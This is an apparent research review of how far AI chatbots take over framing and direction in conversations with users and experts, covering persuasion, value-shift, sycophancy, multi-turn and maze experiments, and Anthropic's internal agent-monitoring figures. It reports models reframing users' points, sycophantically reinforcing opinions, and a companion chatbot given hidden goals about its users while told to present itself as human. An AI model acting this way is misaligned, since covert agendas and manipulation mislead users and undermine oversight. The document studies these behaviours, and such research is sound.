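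Frantzi and colleagues also used cosine distance to measure how far each speaker's turns lay from the opening of the conversation. In every condition, users moved further than the model. This is compatible with the debate experiment, where the model moved more, because someone can move far from where a conversation began without changing her mind about the subject. For example, a user who starts talking about her mother's career moves far from the opening turns and takes the lead over the topic. GPT-4o, meanwhile, had the topic in its instructions. Frantzi and colleagues present the result as exploratory, and it doesn't establish that users were following the model.

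The two experiments also used different baselines for people's opinions. If reading a one-sided argument moves people by 0.7 points and debating with a model moves them by 0.8, the measured effect of debating is 0.1 when compared with reading and 0.8 when compared with hearing no argument. Jiang and colleagues made the first kind of comparison and Frantzi and colleagues the second, so the same chatbot could have produced both results. Since the voice experiment didn't rate the model's own position before and after, the model may have shifted toward the participants' positions there as well.

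Another result from the voice experiment is more relevant to framing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro coded the transcripts and found that GPT-4o had reframed a user's point at least once in 98% of conversations, by changing its meaning, conceptual frame or supposed cause. The figure doesn't measure how often this happened within a conversation or whether users adopted the new frame, but it does show that a model can reframe users' points even without instructions to persuade them.

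### Value priorities after a conversation without advice

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) tested what happens when the model has no position to defend and leaves the decision to the person. The study involved 200 American adults and three more recent models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of three rounds, participants read a different real dilemma from someone seeking advice, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. They wrote their advice, then filled in a questionnaire about their own values.

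Only the second round involved AI. In three groups of 50, participants talked to one of the three models, which was instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend anything or name values to favour. The fourth group used the same screen to read a fixed text that the researchers had compiled from the outputs of all three models. The text restated considerations already in the dilemma, and participants could not reply to it.

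The questionnaire asks people how much they resemble various short portraits, on a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues subtracted the average for social values, such as caring for others and keeping to tradition, from the average for personal ones, such as independence and achievement. They then calculated the effect of a conversation as a difference between two changes:

effect = (chat group after − chat group before) − (reading group after − reading group before)

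The second bracket removes the effects of writing advice, reading AI text and answering a similar questionnaire again. The remaining shift towards personal values was 0.31 to 0.43 points, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. Most of it came from self-enhancement, the group of values concerned with success and power. One task later, with no AI present, the difference had shrunk to nearly zero. The shift was therefore brief, as the typical session took less than half an hour in total.

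A brief shift can still matter if the person decides while it lasts. The hydrologist may well decide what her report will say before she closes the chat. But Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action people recommended, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the shift in priorities changed any advice. Participants' advice did retain words and ideas from their conversations, but it did not become detectably more alike from one participant to another. How much people liked or trusted the model did not predict how far their priorities moved.

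The procedure let the model set part of the framing from the start. To keep participants from revealing which way they leaned, the researchers had every conversation open with the same question, "what are the main things worth weighing here?" Whatever the model then listed first, or at greatest length, could affect what the person thought about next, even if the model avoided giving a recommendation.

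It is less certain that the models' choice of considerations caused the shift. The chat groups could hear new considerations, which the fixed text did not contain. But the chat groups also had to send five messages or stay for ten minutes, so unlike the reading group, they put their own thoughts into words before writing their advice. Perhaps anyone who spends several minutes discussing a stranger's dilemma becomes more sympathetic to that person's ambitions. Adding a group that discusses the dilemma with a human, or writes notes alone, could test this. The experiment establishes that a conversation without recommendations can change priorities for a short time, but not what in the conversation causes the change.

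### Random assignment and expert work

Random assignment supports causal conclusions only about what the researchers assigned. Maier and colleagues assigned rewriting and question mode, so they can attribute the differences in ownership to those formats, at least for people and tasks like theirs. Frantzi and colleagues did not assign sycophancy, which they define as reinforcing users' opinions while avoiding any real challenge. They found it in 87% to 98% of conversations and saw no link between it and changes of opinion. Because so few conversations were free of it, the estimate is compatible with an effect of about half a point in either direction, as large as some of the shifts the conversations produced. Users rated sycophantic conversations as more persuasive, although their opinions did not change more.

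The experiments also limited people's freedom to stop talking to the model, which they have in ordinary use. Participants in the debates had to continue for at least ten minutes, and those talking to the "thinking partner" had to stay for five messages or ten minutes. Anyone who would normally have closed the chat after one unhelpful reply stayed and was counted in the results. The results may therefore overstate models' influence on people who can leave, or understate it for people who choose to talk to models for hours.

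Most participants came from Prolific and had little at stake. They did not have to manufacture the product they invented or live with the consequences of the advice they gave a stranger. The students had more at stake because they needed a working application for a compulsory course, but most were building their first substantial piece of software. In Maier and colleagues' first study, the people with professional knowledge of cars judged the ideas and did not work with the model.

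Experts might respond quite differently. Maier and colleagues point out that people often need knowledge of a field to evaluate a suggestion and build on it, so suggestion mode could work better for experts than it did for the public. They also warn that question mode, which helped people think more widely, might hinder programming or problem-solving, where correctness matters more than novelty. A hydrologist with a deadline may not want to answer five questions before she gets a script, though one good question might have led her to mention the farm sooner.

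None of these experiments compared experts with beginners, or older models with newer ones. Rahman and colleagues used three models, but these came from different companies rather than successive generations. Comparing their results with those from GPT-4 or GPT-4o wouldn't reveal a trend either, because the tasks and measures also differed. A direct test would randomly assign professionals an older or newer model behind the same interface, then count how often each model made suggestions and how often people followed them. Researchers could also put a wrong framing in the model's first reply and record who noticed.

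Such a trial would have to be large to show whether the effects differ between experts and non-experts. Maier and colleagues aimed for about 100 people per group in their first study. If half of each group were experts, the estimated effects for experts and non-experts would each rest on 50 people per group, which makes each margin of error about 1.4 times as wide. Subtracting one effect from the other widens the margin by another factor of 1.4, so it doubles overall. Detecting a difference as large as the original effect would therefore take four times as many people, or 400 per group, 200 of them experts.

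## Tests of whether models lead, follow or accept correction

Large trials with professionals are expensive, so researchers often test different models with the same kind of conversation partner instead. The partner can be a script, a second language model that plays the user, or a few people who follow the same instructions. Because the partner is similar each time, researchers can compare models and see what each one does when the partner adds a fact or changes the task. Tests without people can't show how people would respond to the model.

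### Scripted and simulated partners

Researchers have the most control when the dialogue is fixed in advance. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 open models take over one speaker's lines in existing English dialogues, such as radio interviews, and compared each new line with the human line it replaced. In 79% of comparisons, the models reused the other speaker's words significantly more than the humans had. Unlike in WildChat, who asks and who answers can't explain the difference, because the human and the model were replying at the same point in the same dialogue. But the other speaker's next line is already written, so that speaker can never follow the model.

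A simulated user replies to the model, but not necessarily as a person would. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports that language models playing users keep measurable traces of the assistant role. Pushing a model's internal state towards the user role made its behaviour more realistic, but could also exaggerate that behaviour and blur the differences between individual users.

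Simulated users also seem to react only slightly to which assistant they are talking to. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) had the same simulated user pursue the same goals with different assistants, then tested whether a classifier could identify the assistant from the user's messages alone. With two assistants to choose from, the classifier's average accuracy was between 51.3% and 55.4% in conversations with at least two user messages, compared with 50% for guessing. In conversations with only one user message, written before the assistant had replied, it did no better than chance.

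The same test on real people would be a good check on whether models influence what users write. But if every assistant influenced its users in the same way, the classifier could not tell them apart, and the test would miss the influence.

### Acting, guiding and deferring in a maze

*Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model keeps a task for itself or gives it to its partner. The model and a person each moved a marker through the same small maze, and the game ended when either marker reached the exit. Only one marker could move per turn, and the model decided which one. It could act by moving its own marker, guide by giving the person the turn and recommending a direction, or defer by giving the person the turn without a recommendation. The person was free to ignore any recommendation.

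The researchers varied who was closer to the exit. Either the model needed five moves and the person seven, the model needed seven and the person five, or both needed five. The prompt didn't include these distances, but the model could work them out from its full description of the maze. Each model also attempted 50 mazes alone to show how much help it needed.

| Model | Mazes finished alone | Moved its own marker first: model closer | Equal | Person closer |
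|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 98% | 100% | 100% | 17.5% |
| Command A+ (Cohere) | 100% | 95% | 97.5% | 22.5% |
| Command R (Cohere) | 22% | 70% | 45% | 57.5% |

The three stronger models mostly gave the turn to whichever marker was better placed. Qwen moved its own marker first in 7 of the 40 games where the person was closer. It averaged 5.18 turns across those 40 games instead of 5, which is consistent with one wasted turn in each of the 7. Command A+ did worse when the person was closer. It averaged 6.78 turns, counting an unfinished game as ten, and in 5 of the 40 games neither marker reached the exit in time. Command R's choices had little to do with who was closer.

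No model deferred on its first decision in any condition. Whenever a model involved the person, it also recommended a direction. Over whole games, deferring made up at most 3% of actions. The person often made the move, but the model had nearly always proposed it.

Deferring is a bad choice in this maze, so the results don't show that models are unwilling to give up the lead. The person saw only a small area around their own marker, and the prompt told the model so. If the goal is to finish quickly, a model that has the route has no reason to withhold it. Deferring is also a worse choice when the routes are equal, because moving its own marker is certain to make progress if the model picks the right direction, whereas a partner might go the wrong way. A better test for expert work would give the person information that the model lacks, like the hydrologist's knowledge of the farm, and see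 whether the model lets the person make the decision as well as take the turn.

The human partners were four of the paper's authors, who played 120 games each and knew what the study was about. The prompt described the partner only as a "teammate", so the results don't show how the models treat a partner identified as human. Li and colleagues therefore treat their comparisons as descriptive.

The table includes one comparison between generations from the same company, Command R (August 2024) and Command A+ (May 2026). When the routes were equal, Command R gave the person the first turn in 55% of games and Command A+ in 2.5%. But when the person was closer, Command A+ involved the person more often, in 77.5% of games against 42.5% for Command R. Whether the newer model appears to take over more therefore depends on which games are counted.

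Command R was also a poor guide, since fewer than half of the directions it proposed in the shared games led towards the exit. The extra turns it gave people therefore hardly count as giving them control. A model that involves people because it can't do the task is very different from one that involves them because they can do it better, although both produce a high rate of human involvement.

### Trust in the user's words and the model's own

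In a long conversation, unlike in the maze, the user and the model can disagree about the facts. If they have made incompatible statements, the model's next reply has to rely on one of them. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, use the term "user-assistant bias" for a consistent tendency to favour one side. If the hydrologist has written that her sensor was new in February, and the model has since described it as ten years old, a model with user bias relies on her statement and a model with the opposite bias relies on its own.

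Pan and colleagues built a set of about 8,000 multi-turn conversations to measure and change the bias. They used part of it to test 26 commercial models and 26 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The commercial models favoured the user to varying degrees. Among the open-weight models, those trained to follow instructions clearly favoured the user, while reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did so only weakly.

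The cause isn't clear from that difference alone, since reasoning models differ from others in many ways. Pan and colleagues therefore trained models under controlled conditions, changing one step at a time. They found that training on human preferences increased user bias, while training on written-out reasoning decreased it. They could also move the bias in either direction with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more probable. The change carried over to debates about philosophy, facts and policy that weren't in the training set.

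This study offers some of the best evidence on why one model might accept a correction that another resists, because the researchers assigned the training themselves. It also suggests that newer models could become harder to redirect if developers put more weight on reasoning and less on pleasing raters. But a model with weak user bias is not necessarily stubborn. It may give equal weight to both sides because it judges each statement on its merits. The study first appeared in August 2025, so its results may not hold for models released in 2026.

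User bias also differs from letting the user lead. A model with strong user bias would immediately accept the hydrologist's point about the farm, but it would do the same if she had the date of the pumping wrong. A person overseeing a model's work needs it to be willing to change course for good reasons. Researchers can't detect that willingness from whose statement the model repeats unless they also record who was right.

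### Contests over values

Some disagreements have no correct answer. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) had two language models discuss personal dilemmas for ten turns. One model played the user and pushed towards a value such as security. The other played the assistant, and the researchers steered it towards the same value or a competing one, such as self-direction. Some steering methods used written instructions, and others used activation steering, which alters the numbers inside the model.

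The study tracked the assistant's values with a probe, a small program that estimates from the model's internal numbers how strongly it is expressing each value. Relative alignment at turn *t* is the difference between the standardised scores for the two competing values:

Aₜ = zₜ(value a) − zₜ(value b)

Value a is the one the assistant favours when nobody pressures it. The paper averages Aₜ over the ten turns of each conversation and calls the result the Temporal Effect (TE, unrelated to transfer entropy). A second figure, net drift, is the last value of Aₜ minus the first.

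When neither the user nor the researchers pushed for a value, the three assistants (Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1) favoured self-direction over security. They also favoured universalism (concern for the welfare of all) over power, but less strongly. When only the user pushed, the assistants tended to follow, enough to reverse their preference for universalism but not their preference for self-direction. When the user and the researchers pushed in opposite directions, the value the assistant already favoured came out ahead in 39 of 48 cases, whichever side was pushing for it.

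Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's own bias determines which side wins. That is true of the final score, but it may only mean that the two pushes were about equally strong. Suppose a model has a bias of 0.5 towards self-direction, the user pushes it 0.4 towards security, and its instructions push it 0.4 back. The pushes cancel out and the score stays at 0.5, so self-direction wins whichever value the user pushes towards. The conversations in which only the user pushed are more informative about whether users can shift a model, and in those the model moved.

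Early success often faded. When written instructions favoured self-direction and the user pushed for security, Qwen's score fell from 2.10 in its first reply to between 0.1 and 0.4 in its second, and it stayed there. Much of this fall had little to do with the user's arguments, since Qwen's score on the same pair of values also dropped by 0.87 over the conversation when nobody pushed, compared with 1.18 when only the user pushed for security.

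One Llama model moved back towards its default even though its instructions and the user both favoured power. It moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and by the seventh turn it was expressing more universalism than power. A person who checks only a model's first few replies could therefore easily misjudge where it will end up. The effect of activation steering faded less, but in some conditions the replies collapsed into repetitive loops.

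The probe is only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its scores for these conversations against human judgement. The assistants are also much smaller than the leading commercial models. Liscio and colleagues warn against treating a simulated user's influence as evidence about real users.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People rarely state everything they need in their first message. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) took tasks from existing tests, such as school maths problems and database queries, and split each instruction into pieces. GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. Models kept 95% of their original score when all the pieces came in a single message, so rewording explains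 little of the drop.

The models became much less reliable. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. Performance in the best runs (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. A user who made the same request with the same facts might therefore get a correct answer one day and a badly wrong one the next.

Much of the explanation is that the models, in effect, took control of the framing early, and users who kept supplying facts didn't regain it. The models tended to propose full answers before they had the whole request, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then to rely on those answers in later turns. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which may be why the two reasoning models in the study, whose replies were about a third longer, did no better than the rest.

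Explicit correction raised scores, but they stayed below those for a complete instruction given at the start. In the variant that tested this, the user finished by telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong and restating every requirement. Warning the model beforehand that the conversation would have several turns and an incomplete request raised scores by only about 1%.

Laban and colleagues recommend starting a new conversation with all the requirements gathered into one message. This removes the model's earlier framing if the user hasn't adopted it. If the hydrologist asked for a summary of her requests, and one of them was to correct the other wells for drift, the faulty-sensor framing would carry over to the new conversation.

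They also believe that their simulations understate how often models get lost with real people, who misunderstand things and change their minds. That is plausible, but real people also help by objecting as soon as an answer looks wrong, which the standard simulated user didn't do.

All 15 models are now old. Laban's team retested with models from GPT-5 onward and found a fall of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The improvement from 39% to 33% may be smaller than it seems, because The Decoder describes a comparison with a single message containing all the pieces, whereas the 39% comes from a comparison with the original instruction. Compared with the single message, the old fall would be about 36% (1 − 0.61/0.95), so the improvement would be about three percentage points.

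### Changing course midway

The user's goal never changed in those conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested nine models in conversations where the user adds details, revises them or switches to a related task. For example, a user might ask for a restaurant in New York, change the city to Brooklyn, then ask the model to book a table. The researchers built each conversation backwards from a problem with a known answer, so that it ended with that problem and they could check the final answer automatically.

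These are the results for GPT 5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study. Each kind of change happened twice per conversation, and the last row combines all three.

| Correct final answers | Maths | Databases | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request at the start | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details added | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
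| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

So a person can change course midway, and changing a detail does little harm to the results. The gain in software is two problems out of 50. Switching the task does more harm in maths and databases, and the maths results got worse if the user made further changes after the switch. The hydrologist's last message is this kind of switch, from drafting a paragraph to comparing two sets of readings, and some of the earlier context is still relevant.

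These errors arise partly because models lose track of what the user currently wants. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the current request in the maths conversations, it was right 96% of the time after two revisions but 82% after two switches. Restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on databases after task switches from 65% to 75%, below the 80% it achieved with a complete request. Some errors therefore remained even when the model was given the full current request.

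The good results for revision don't show that a model will give up a framing it introduced itself, because the scripted user changed only details the user had specified earlier and never told the model that its own diagnosis was wrong. Replacing New York with Brooklyn is much easier for a model to accept than learning that a neighbour's pump caused a problem it has already spent three messages blaming on a faulty sensor. To test this, researchers would need to plant a wrong diagnosis in the model's first reply, have the user reject it later, and check how much of it remains in the final answer.

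In the conversations that combined all three changes, newer GPT models did better on web search but not on maths. GPT 5.1, 5.2 and 5.5 scored 34%, 50% and 57% on web search, and 82%, 83% and 80.5% on maths. Tack and colleagues also report scores of 0% on software for GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3. These zeros don't necessarily show that the models misunderstood the change of plan, because several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly on reading code. Two other models had a limit of 200.

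Progress on MultiChallenge, another test of long conversations, has been similarly uneven. Scale Labs reports that Google's Gemini models nearly doubled their score from the earliest generation to Gemini 3 Pro, while OpenAI's models gained only 0.22 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and Anthropic's models improved modestly.

### Why newer models may take more of the lead

These tests show that training can change how readily a model takes over or gives way, though they don't explain why ChatGPT made more suggestions after GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues changed whose statements a model relies on. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trains models to wait while a request is incomplete, then answer the assembled request as they would if they had received it all at once. This largely closed the gap that Laban and colleagues had found, at least for incomplete requests in small open models. If modest extra training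 can do that, premature answering is more likely a habit than a limit on what the models can do.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also attributes the problem to a gap between what users express and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. It argues that larger models alone won't fix this, and uses a second model to turn users' vague messages into explicit instructions for the first. This may well improve the answers, but it lets the second model frame the problem before the first starts working on it.

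These are researchers' experiments and don't show what the developers of commercial chatbots did. The remaining explanations are therefore conjecture, though some are quite plausible.

Developers have begun to train models on whole conversations instead of single replies. Suppose that raters prefer an immediate answer over a clarifying question 70% of the time, but that the finished work is right in 60% of conversations that begin with a question and only 40% of those that begin with an answer. Training on single replies then favours answering at once, while training on the final result favours asking. A reward specifically for good clarifying questions would also favour asking. Either change would make a model take the initiative more often, though the person could have more say over the framing than with a model that guesses.

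Researchers have been working on training models over whole conversations. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *CollabLLM*, whose subtitle describes turning "passive responders" into "active collaborators". But Tack and colleagues write that developers and researchers still mostly train and evaluate models on single, fully specified requests. If they are right, whole-conversation training can't explain much of the change so far.

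A simpler explanation for follow-up offers could be a line in the chatbot's hidden instructions, which a company can add without changing the model. It might do so because offers are useful or because they keep people talking, and the transcripts would look the same in both cases. An outsider could partly test whether the offers come from the product or from training by sending the same requests to the same model through the chatbot and through the developer's programming interface, which lets customers write their own instructions. The product would be the likely cause if the offers appeared only in the chatbot, and training would be if they appeared in both.

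Greater ability may matter too, because a model that can finish a task alone has less need to ask. The three models that could solve the maze nearly always moved first when the routes were equal, which fits this idea. But there were only four models, and they also differed in age, maker and settings, so this is weak evidence that ability was the cause. The same three models also didn't do everything themselves, since they gave the person the turn in most games where the person was closer.

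## Interviews, field studies and case reports

Yun and colleagues studied whether people notice or mind when a model takes over a conversation, which tests with mazes or scripted dialogues can't show. They built a companion chatbot called Day, let 22 adults chat with it for about a month in the summer of 2025, then interviewed each of them. The participants, recruited through personal contacts, had an average age of 24, and many were students. They had to complete only eight five-minute chats, but on average they spent 3.4 hours talking to Day. Together they had about 192 sessions.

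Two models ran the chatbot Day. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the person's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile and a list of goals for the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote the replies, and its instructions included those goals and one of two strategies. The "vertical" strategy was to stay on a topic and keep asking about it, even if the person tried to get away from it. The "horizontal" strategy was to follow the person's cues, but also to get bored and change the subject. Participants knew Day was a chatbot, although it had instructions to present itself as human. They didn't know about the goals or the strategies.

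### Planting a cue, insisting and yielding

Yun and colleagues describe the two sides as renegotiating control at every turn. In their model, Day opens with a question, such as how a meeting went, and the person can leave or reply in one of three ways. A minimal answer ("it was fine") gives Day nothing to follow up, so Day can either insist on a fuller answer or yield and try another topic. A cue ("totally crazy") suggests a direction without spelling it out, and Day can ask more about it. Trolling ("i ate a pencil") tests Day's limits, and Day can play along or ask the person to be serious. The person's next message starts the cycle again.

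Under the rules from the telephone studies, "it was fine" leaves Day in control because it is an assertion that answers a question. The newer model describes short answers better, because it recognizes that a curt reply can be a refusal to follow, which forces the other side to insist or give way. The hydrologist's "OK" was just as short but had the opposite effect, since the AI system took it as permission to go on.

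Participants often used these moves on purpose. One answered Day's questions with questions of her own, so that Day would work for her and not the other way round. Another took over as interviewer because he wanted to start the topics himself. Day didn't always go along with a change of subject. When one man tried to drop a topic, Day objected that it was invested now, which startled him. A woman who tried to change the subject kept ending up back on law school. Another participant was glad when Day changed the subject, because when she vented to ChatGPT, it just agreed with her and she kept spiralling.

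Half the participants reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of its questions. One said Day controlled the flow "because they don't stop asking questions". This fits the 2021 Alexa experiments, where users wrote or said slightly more when the bot asked less.

Counting who leads is still hard with this approach. Twelve of the 22 participants treated some of Day's suggestions as calls to action, and one went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had suggested it. Yun and colleagues coded such cases partly as human agency, because the person carried out the action. Under the labels used for the donated ChatGPT histories, his agreement would probably have counted as successful steering by the chatbot. Both descriptions are accurate, since Day suggested the action and the man carried it out.

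### After participants saw the instructions

In the interviews, participants first spent 20 minutes going through their own conversations and pointing out anything notable, then 10 minutes reading excerpts from other people's. Finally, they saw what Gemini had written about them, including a profile, advice on how to talk to them and goals for future conversations.

All 22 saw their conversations differently afterwards, but not all of them felt less in control. One woman began to think that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". One man was pleased because the hidden goals had spared him a dull conversation partner. Another woman thought it made no difference, since people can vacuum without knowing how a vacuum cleaner works.

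The reveal did more to change people's sense of how much they had influenced Day. One participant had believed that Day learned not to dig deeper, then discovered that the horizontal version never dug deeper. Three laughed at themselves for changing their own behaviour to try to change Day's. Eleven became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to adapt. Sixteen still credited Day with adapting to them, and they may have been partly right, because Gemini updated its plan from their chats before every session.

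People's sense of control was therefore a poor guide to how much control they had. One man said he had never felt out of control, because he could tell how Day was using the context to produce each answer. He understood the technology but didn't know that Day had goals for him. An expert in language models could easily make the same mistake.

Yun and colleagues could have checked some of these impressions by counting how often Day changed the subject when a participant tried to, since they had nearly 3,700 messages and knew which strategy was running on each date. But their analysis of control covers what people said in the interviews. They also report no ratings of felt control from before and after the reveal, so the average change is unknown. And by the time participants saw the instructions, they had spent half an hour rereading conversations, which alone could have changed their minds.

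Interviews with so few people can show what kinds of experience occur, but they give only a rough idea of how common each one is. If one person in ten has a certain experience, such as being dragged back to a topic, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 people will have had it (1 − 0.9²²). But if half of the 22 sense an agenda, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and that range assumes a random sample, which this wasn't. The strategies are also hard to compare, because Day switched between them on fixed dates, so many participants encountered the horizontal version only after they had got used to the vertical one.

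### Researchers working outside their own field

People have more reason to keep directing the conversation when it is part of their work. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (Hayati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers whose projects combined a field they knew well with one they knew less well. For one or two weeks between July and September 2025, participants worked on their own projects with the free version of ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode, which searches widely and writes a long report with citations. They recorded what they wanted from each piece of work and rated whether they had got it. Hayati and colleagues analysed 411 prompts and interviewed all 15 participants.

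People were able to steer the AI when they were specific, persisted over several prompts and could draw on their own knowledge. A chemist who had asked a narrow factual question about a protein interaction got a more useful answer when she asked why the interaction happened. Another chemist got Deep Research to connect chemistry with biology only by stressing in the prompt that molecules interact differently in cells and in animals.

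Some users had limited control over the AI's responses. A bioinformatics researcher asked for only human studies but got work on mice. A historian felt she had less control when she asked for specific numbers. A sociologist could control the direction of a conversation but not the answer, and a computer scientist found the system "too automatic" to control in detail.

Including the mouse studies was a different kind of failure from the one in the hydrologist's conversation. The researcher chose the topic and gave a clear command, which would count as control under the telephone rules, but the tool didn't carry it out. This failure is easy to notice, because most studies of mice mention mice in the title or summary. A report that cites the right kind of study but misstates its findings is much harder to catch, though one participant, an industrial engineer, caught Deep Research crediting a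 real paper with a finding that wasn't in it.

Whether people catch such errors depends heavily on the field. Twelve of the 15 participants rated their confidence at 8 or more out of 10 in their main field, but only four did in their second field. They found the tools more helpful in the second field, where they were less able to check the output. Hayati and colleagues call this an expertise paradox. Comparing the same people across two fields gives stronger evidence than comparing experts with beginners, although the participants brought different tasks to each field.

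The paradox helps explain the hydrologist's mistake. She knows groundwater, but sensor drift is a matter of electronics. When the model turned her question about water into one about a sensor, much less of her expertise applied, and the problem was now outside the field where she could judge the answer.

Something similar happened to the first chemist. Deep Research used the literature of cell biology, her second field, to suggest a possible explanation for an effect in her results, and she drew on it in the discussion section of her manuscript. She chose the problem and decided what to write, but the framing came partly from the model. The explanation may well be right, but Hayati and colleagues recorded only whether participants found the help useful and deliberately did not check whether it was correct.

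Participants seem to have steered ChatGPT more in fields they knew less well. Hayati and colleagues labelled each prompt with one or more functions, such as asking for an explanation or giving feedback. Prompts averaged about four labels per goal in participants' main fields and almost nine in their second fields, where participants also spent more of their effort refining the answers. But "refining" includes follow-up questions as well as corrections, so some of the difference may come from people learning, or following up on whatever ChatGPT had just raised. Two of the 15 participants also wrote about 43% of the prompts, so the averages may mostly reflect those two people's habits.

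Participants kept directing the most original parts of their work, partly because the tools were no use there. None of the three goals that needed something unprecedented was met. The people who described this difficulty were proving new theorems or making new molecules. However, these were free tools from 2025, and a model that could help with a new theorem might also take over more of the proof.

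### Published cases

Case reports could show how experts work with more capable models if they record who chose the problem, who proposed the approach, who noticed the errors and who decided when to stop. OpenAI has published a collection of early cases of researchers working with GPT-5, a model from 2025, in mathematics, physics, biology and other sciences. In one, a team led by the physician Derya Unutmaz had spent months trying to explain a puzzling change in human immune cells before GPT-5 contributed anything, so the scientists chose the problem.

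The model's contributions in the collection range from searching the literature and speeding up calculations to writing new proofs of unsolved propositions. A literature search leaves the approach to the scientist, but a model that writes a new proof supplies the approach itself, so who decided the next step must have varied a great deal from case to case.

The collection also documents limitations, but OpenAI chose the cases. They can show that a certain division of work is possible, but not how often experts keep or lose the lead. Suppose scientists try a model on 100 problems, and it helps with ten and leads them to pursue a wrong explanation in 20. A collection of the ten successes could be accurate and still leave out the 20 wrong explanations.

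### Claude's share of research at Anthropic

AI companies' figures about their own research cover newer models and far more work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The rating scale comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* give the definitions of the top three levels:

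| Level | Claude's part | The person's part | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task | Directs it closely | Over 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Does most of a task from a high-level prompt | Supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, then plans, builds, tests and deploys a solution | None | 0% |

(The figure for AL3 follows from Anthropic's statement that more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above.)

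"Leads" means less here than in ordinary speech. At AL4 a person normally still chooses the problem, because finding it is part of the definition of AL5. Claude chooses most of the steps, and how much of the framing it chooses depends on what the prompt leaves open. If the hydrologist typed "write up why well 4 dropped in March" and got back a finished report, Claude would be leading on this scale. The Human Agency Scale could still count the same work as human-led if Claude had needed her description of the wells.

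The share was under 1% in February, according to Raj, while Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% in March. Both figures imply a steep rise, but the share of work above a threshold can rise much faster than autonomy itself. Suppose that Claude did 45% of the work on a quarter of all tasks in February, and 55% by August. If "most" means more than half, the share of tasks that Claude leads rises from zero to 25%, although Claude does only a little more of each. With so much of Anthropic's work at AL3, a modest change in autonomy could move a lot of it above the threshold. The change may also have been large, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

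*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic used Claude to rate Claude's role in the company's work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people did these tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement.

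Using a separate judge prevents the investigator from grading its own findings, but two Claude models may well share the same blind spots. For example, an agent might take 50 steps while a researcher types one line that changes the project's direction. A model reading the record could easily credit the agent with leading, because the agent produced nearly all of it. Ratings of the same tasks by the people who did them would show how large this error is.

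About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August, supervised partly by automated monitors. One monitor checks every action before it happens, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that Anthropic analysed. Another reviews what agents have already done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

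These monitors look for threats and dangerous actions, so they would probably miss an agent harmlessly pursuing a mistaken line of research. Whoever wrote the prompt has to catch that, and none of these numbers measures how closely that person reads the result. A researcher who examines every experiment and one who glances at the final graph could both be supervising at AL4.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research decisions. According to gentic.news, an AI news site, it also compares the next steps that people and models chose in research sessions. The best model made the better choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and a newer model did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

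This is a rare comparison of older and newer models on the next step of expert work, but it measures whose choice was better and doesn't show whose choice people followed. It does give researchers a reason to follow the model's suggestions. If there were no ties, a researcher who always took the suggestion would choose the better step 64% of the time, compared with 36% for one who always refused it. To do better than 64%, a researcher would have to be able to tell the good suggestions from the bad.

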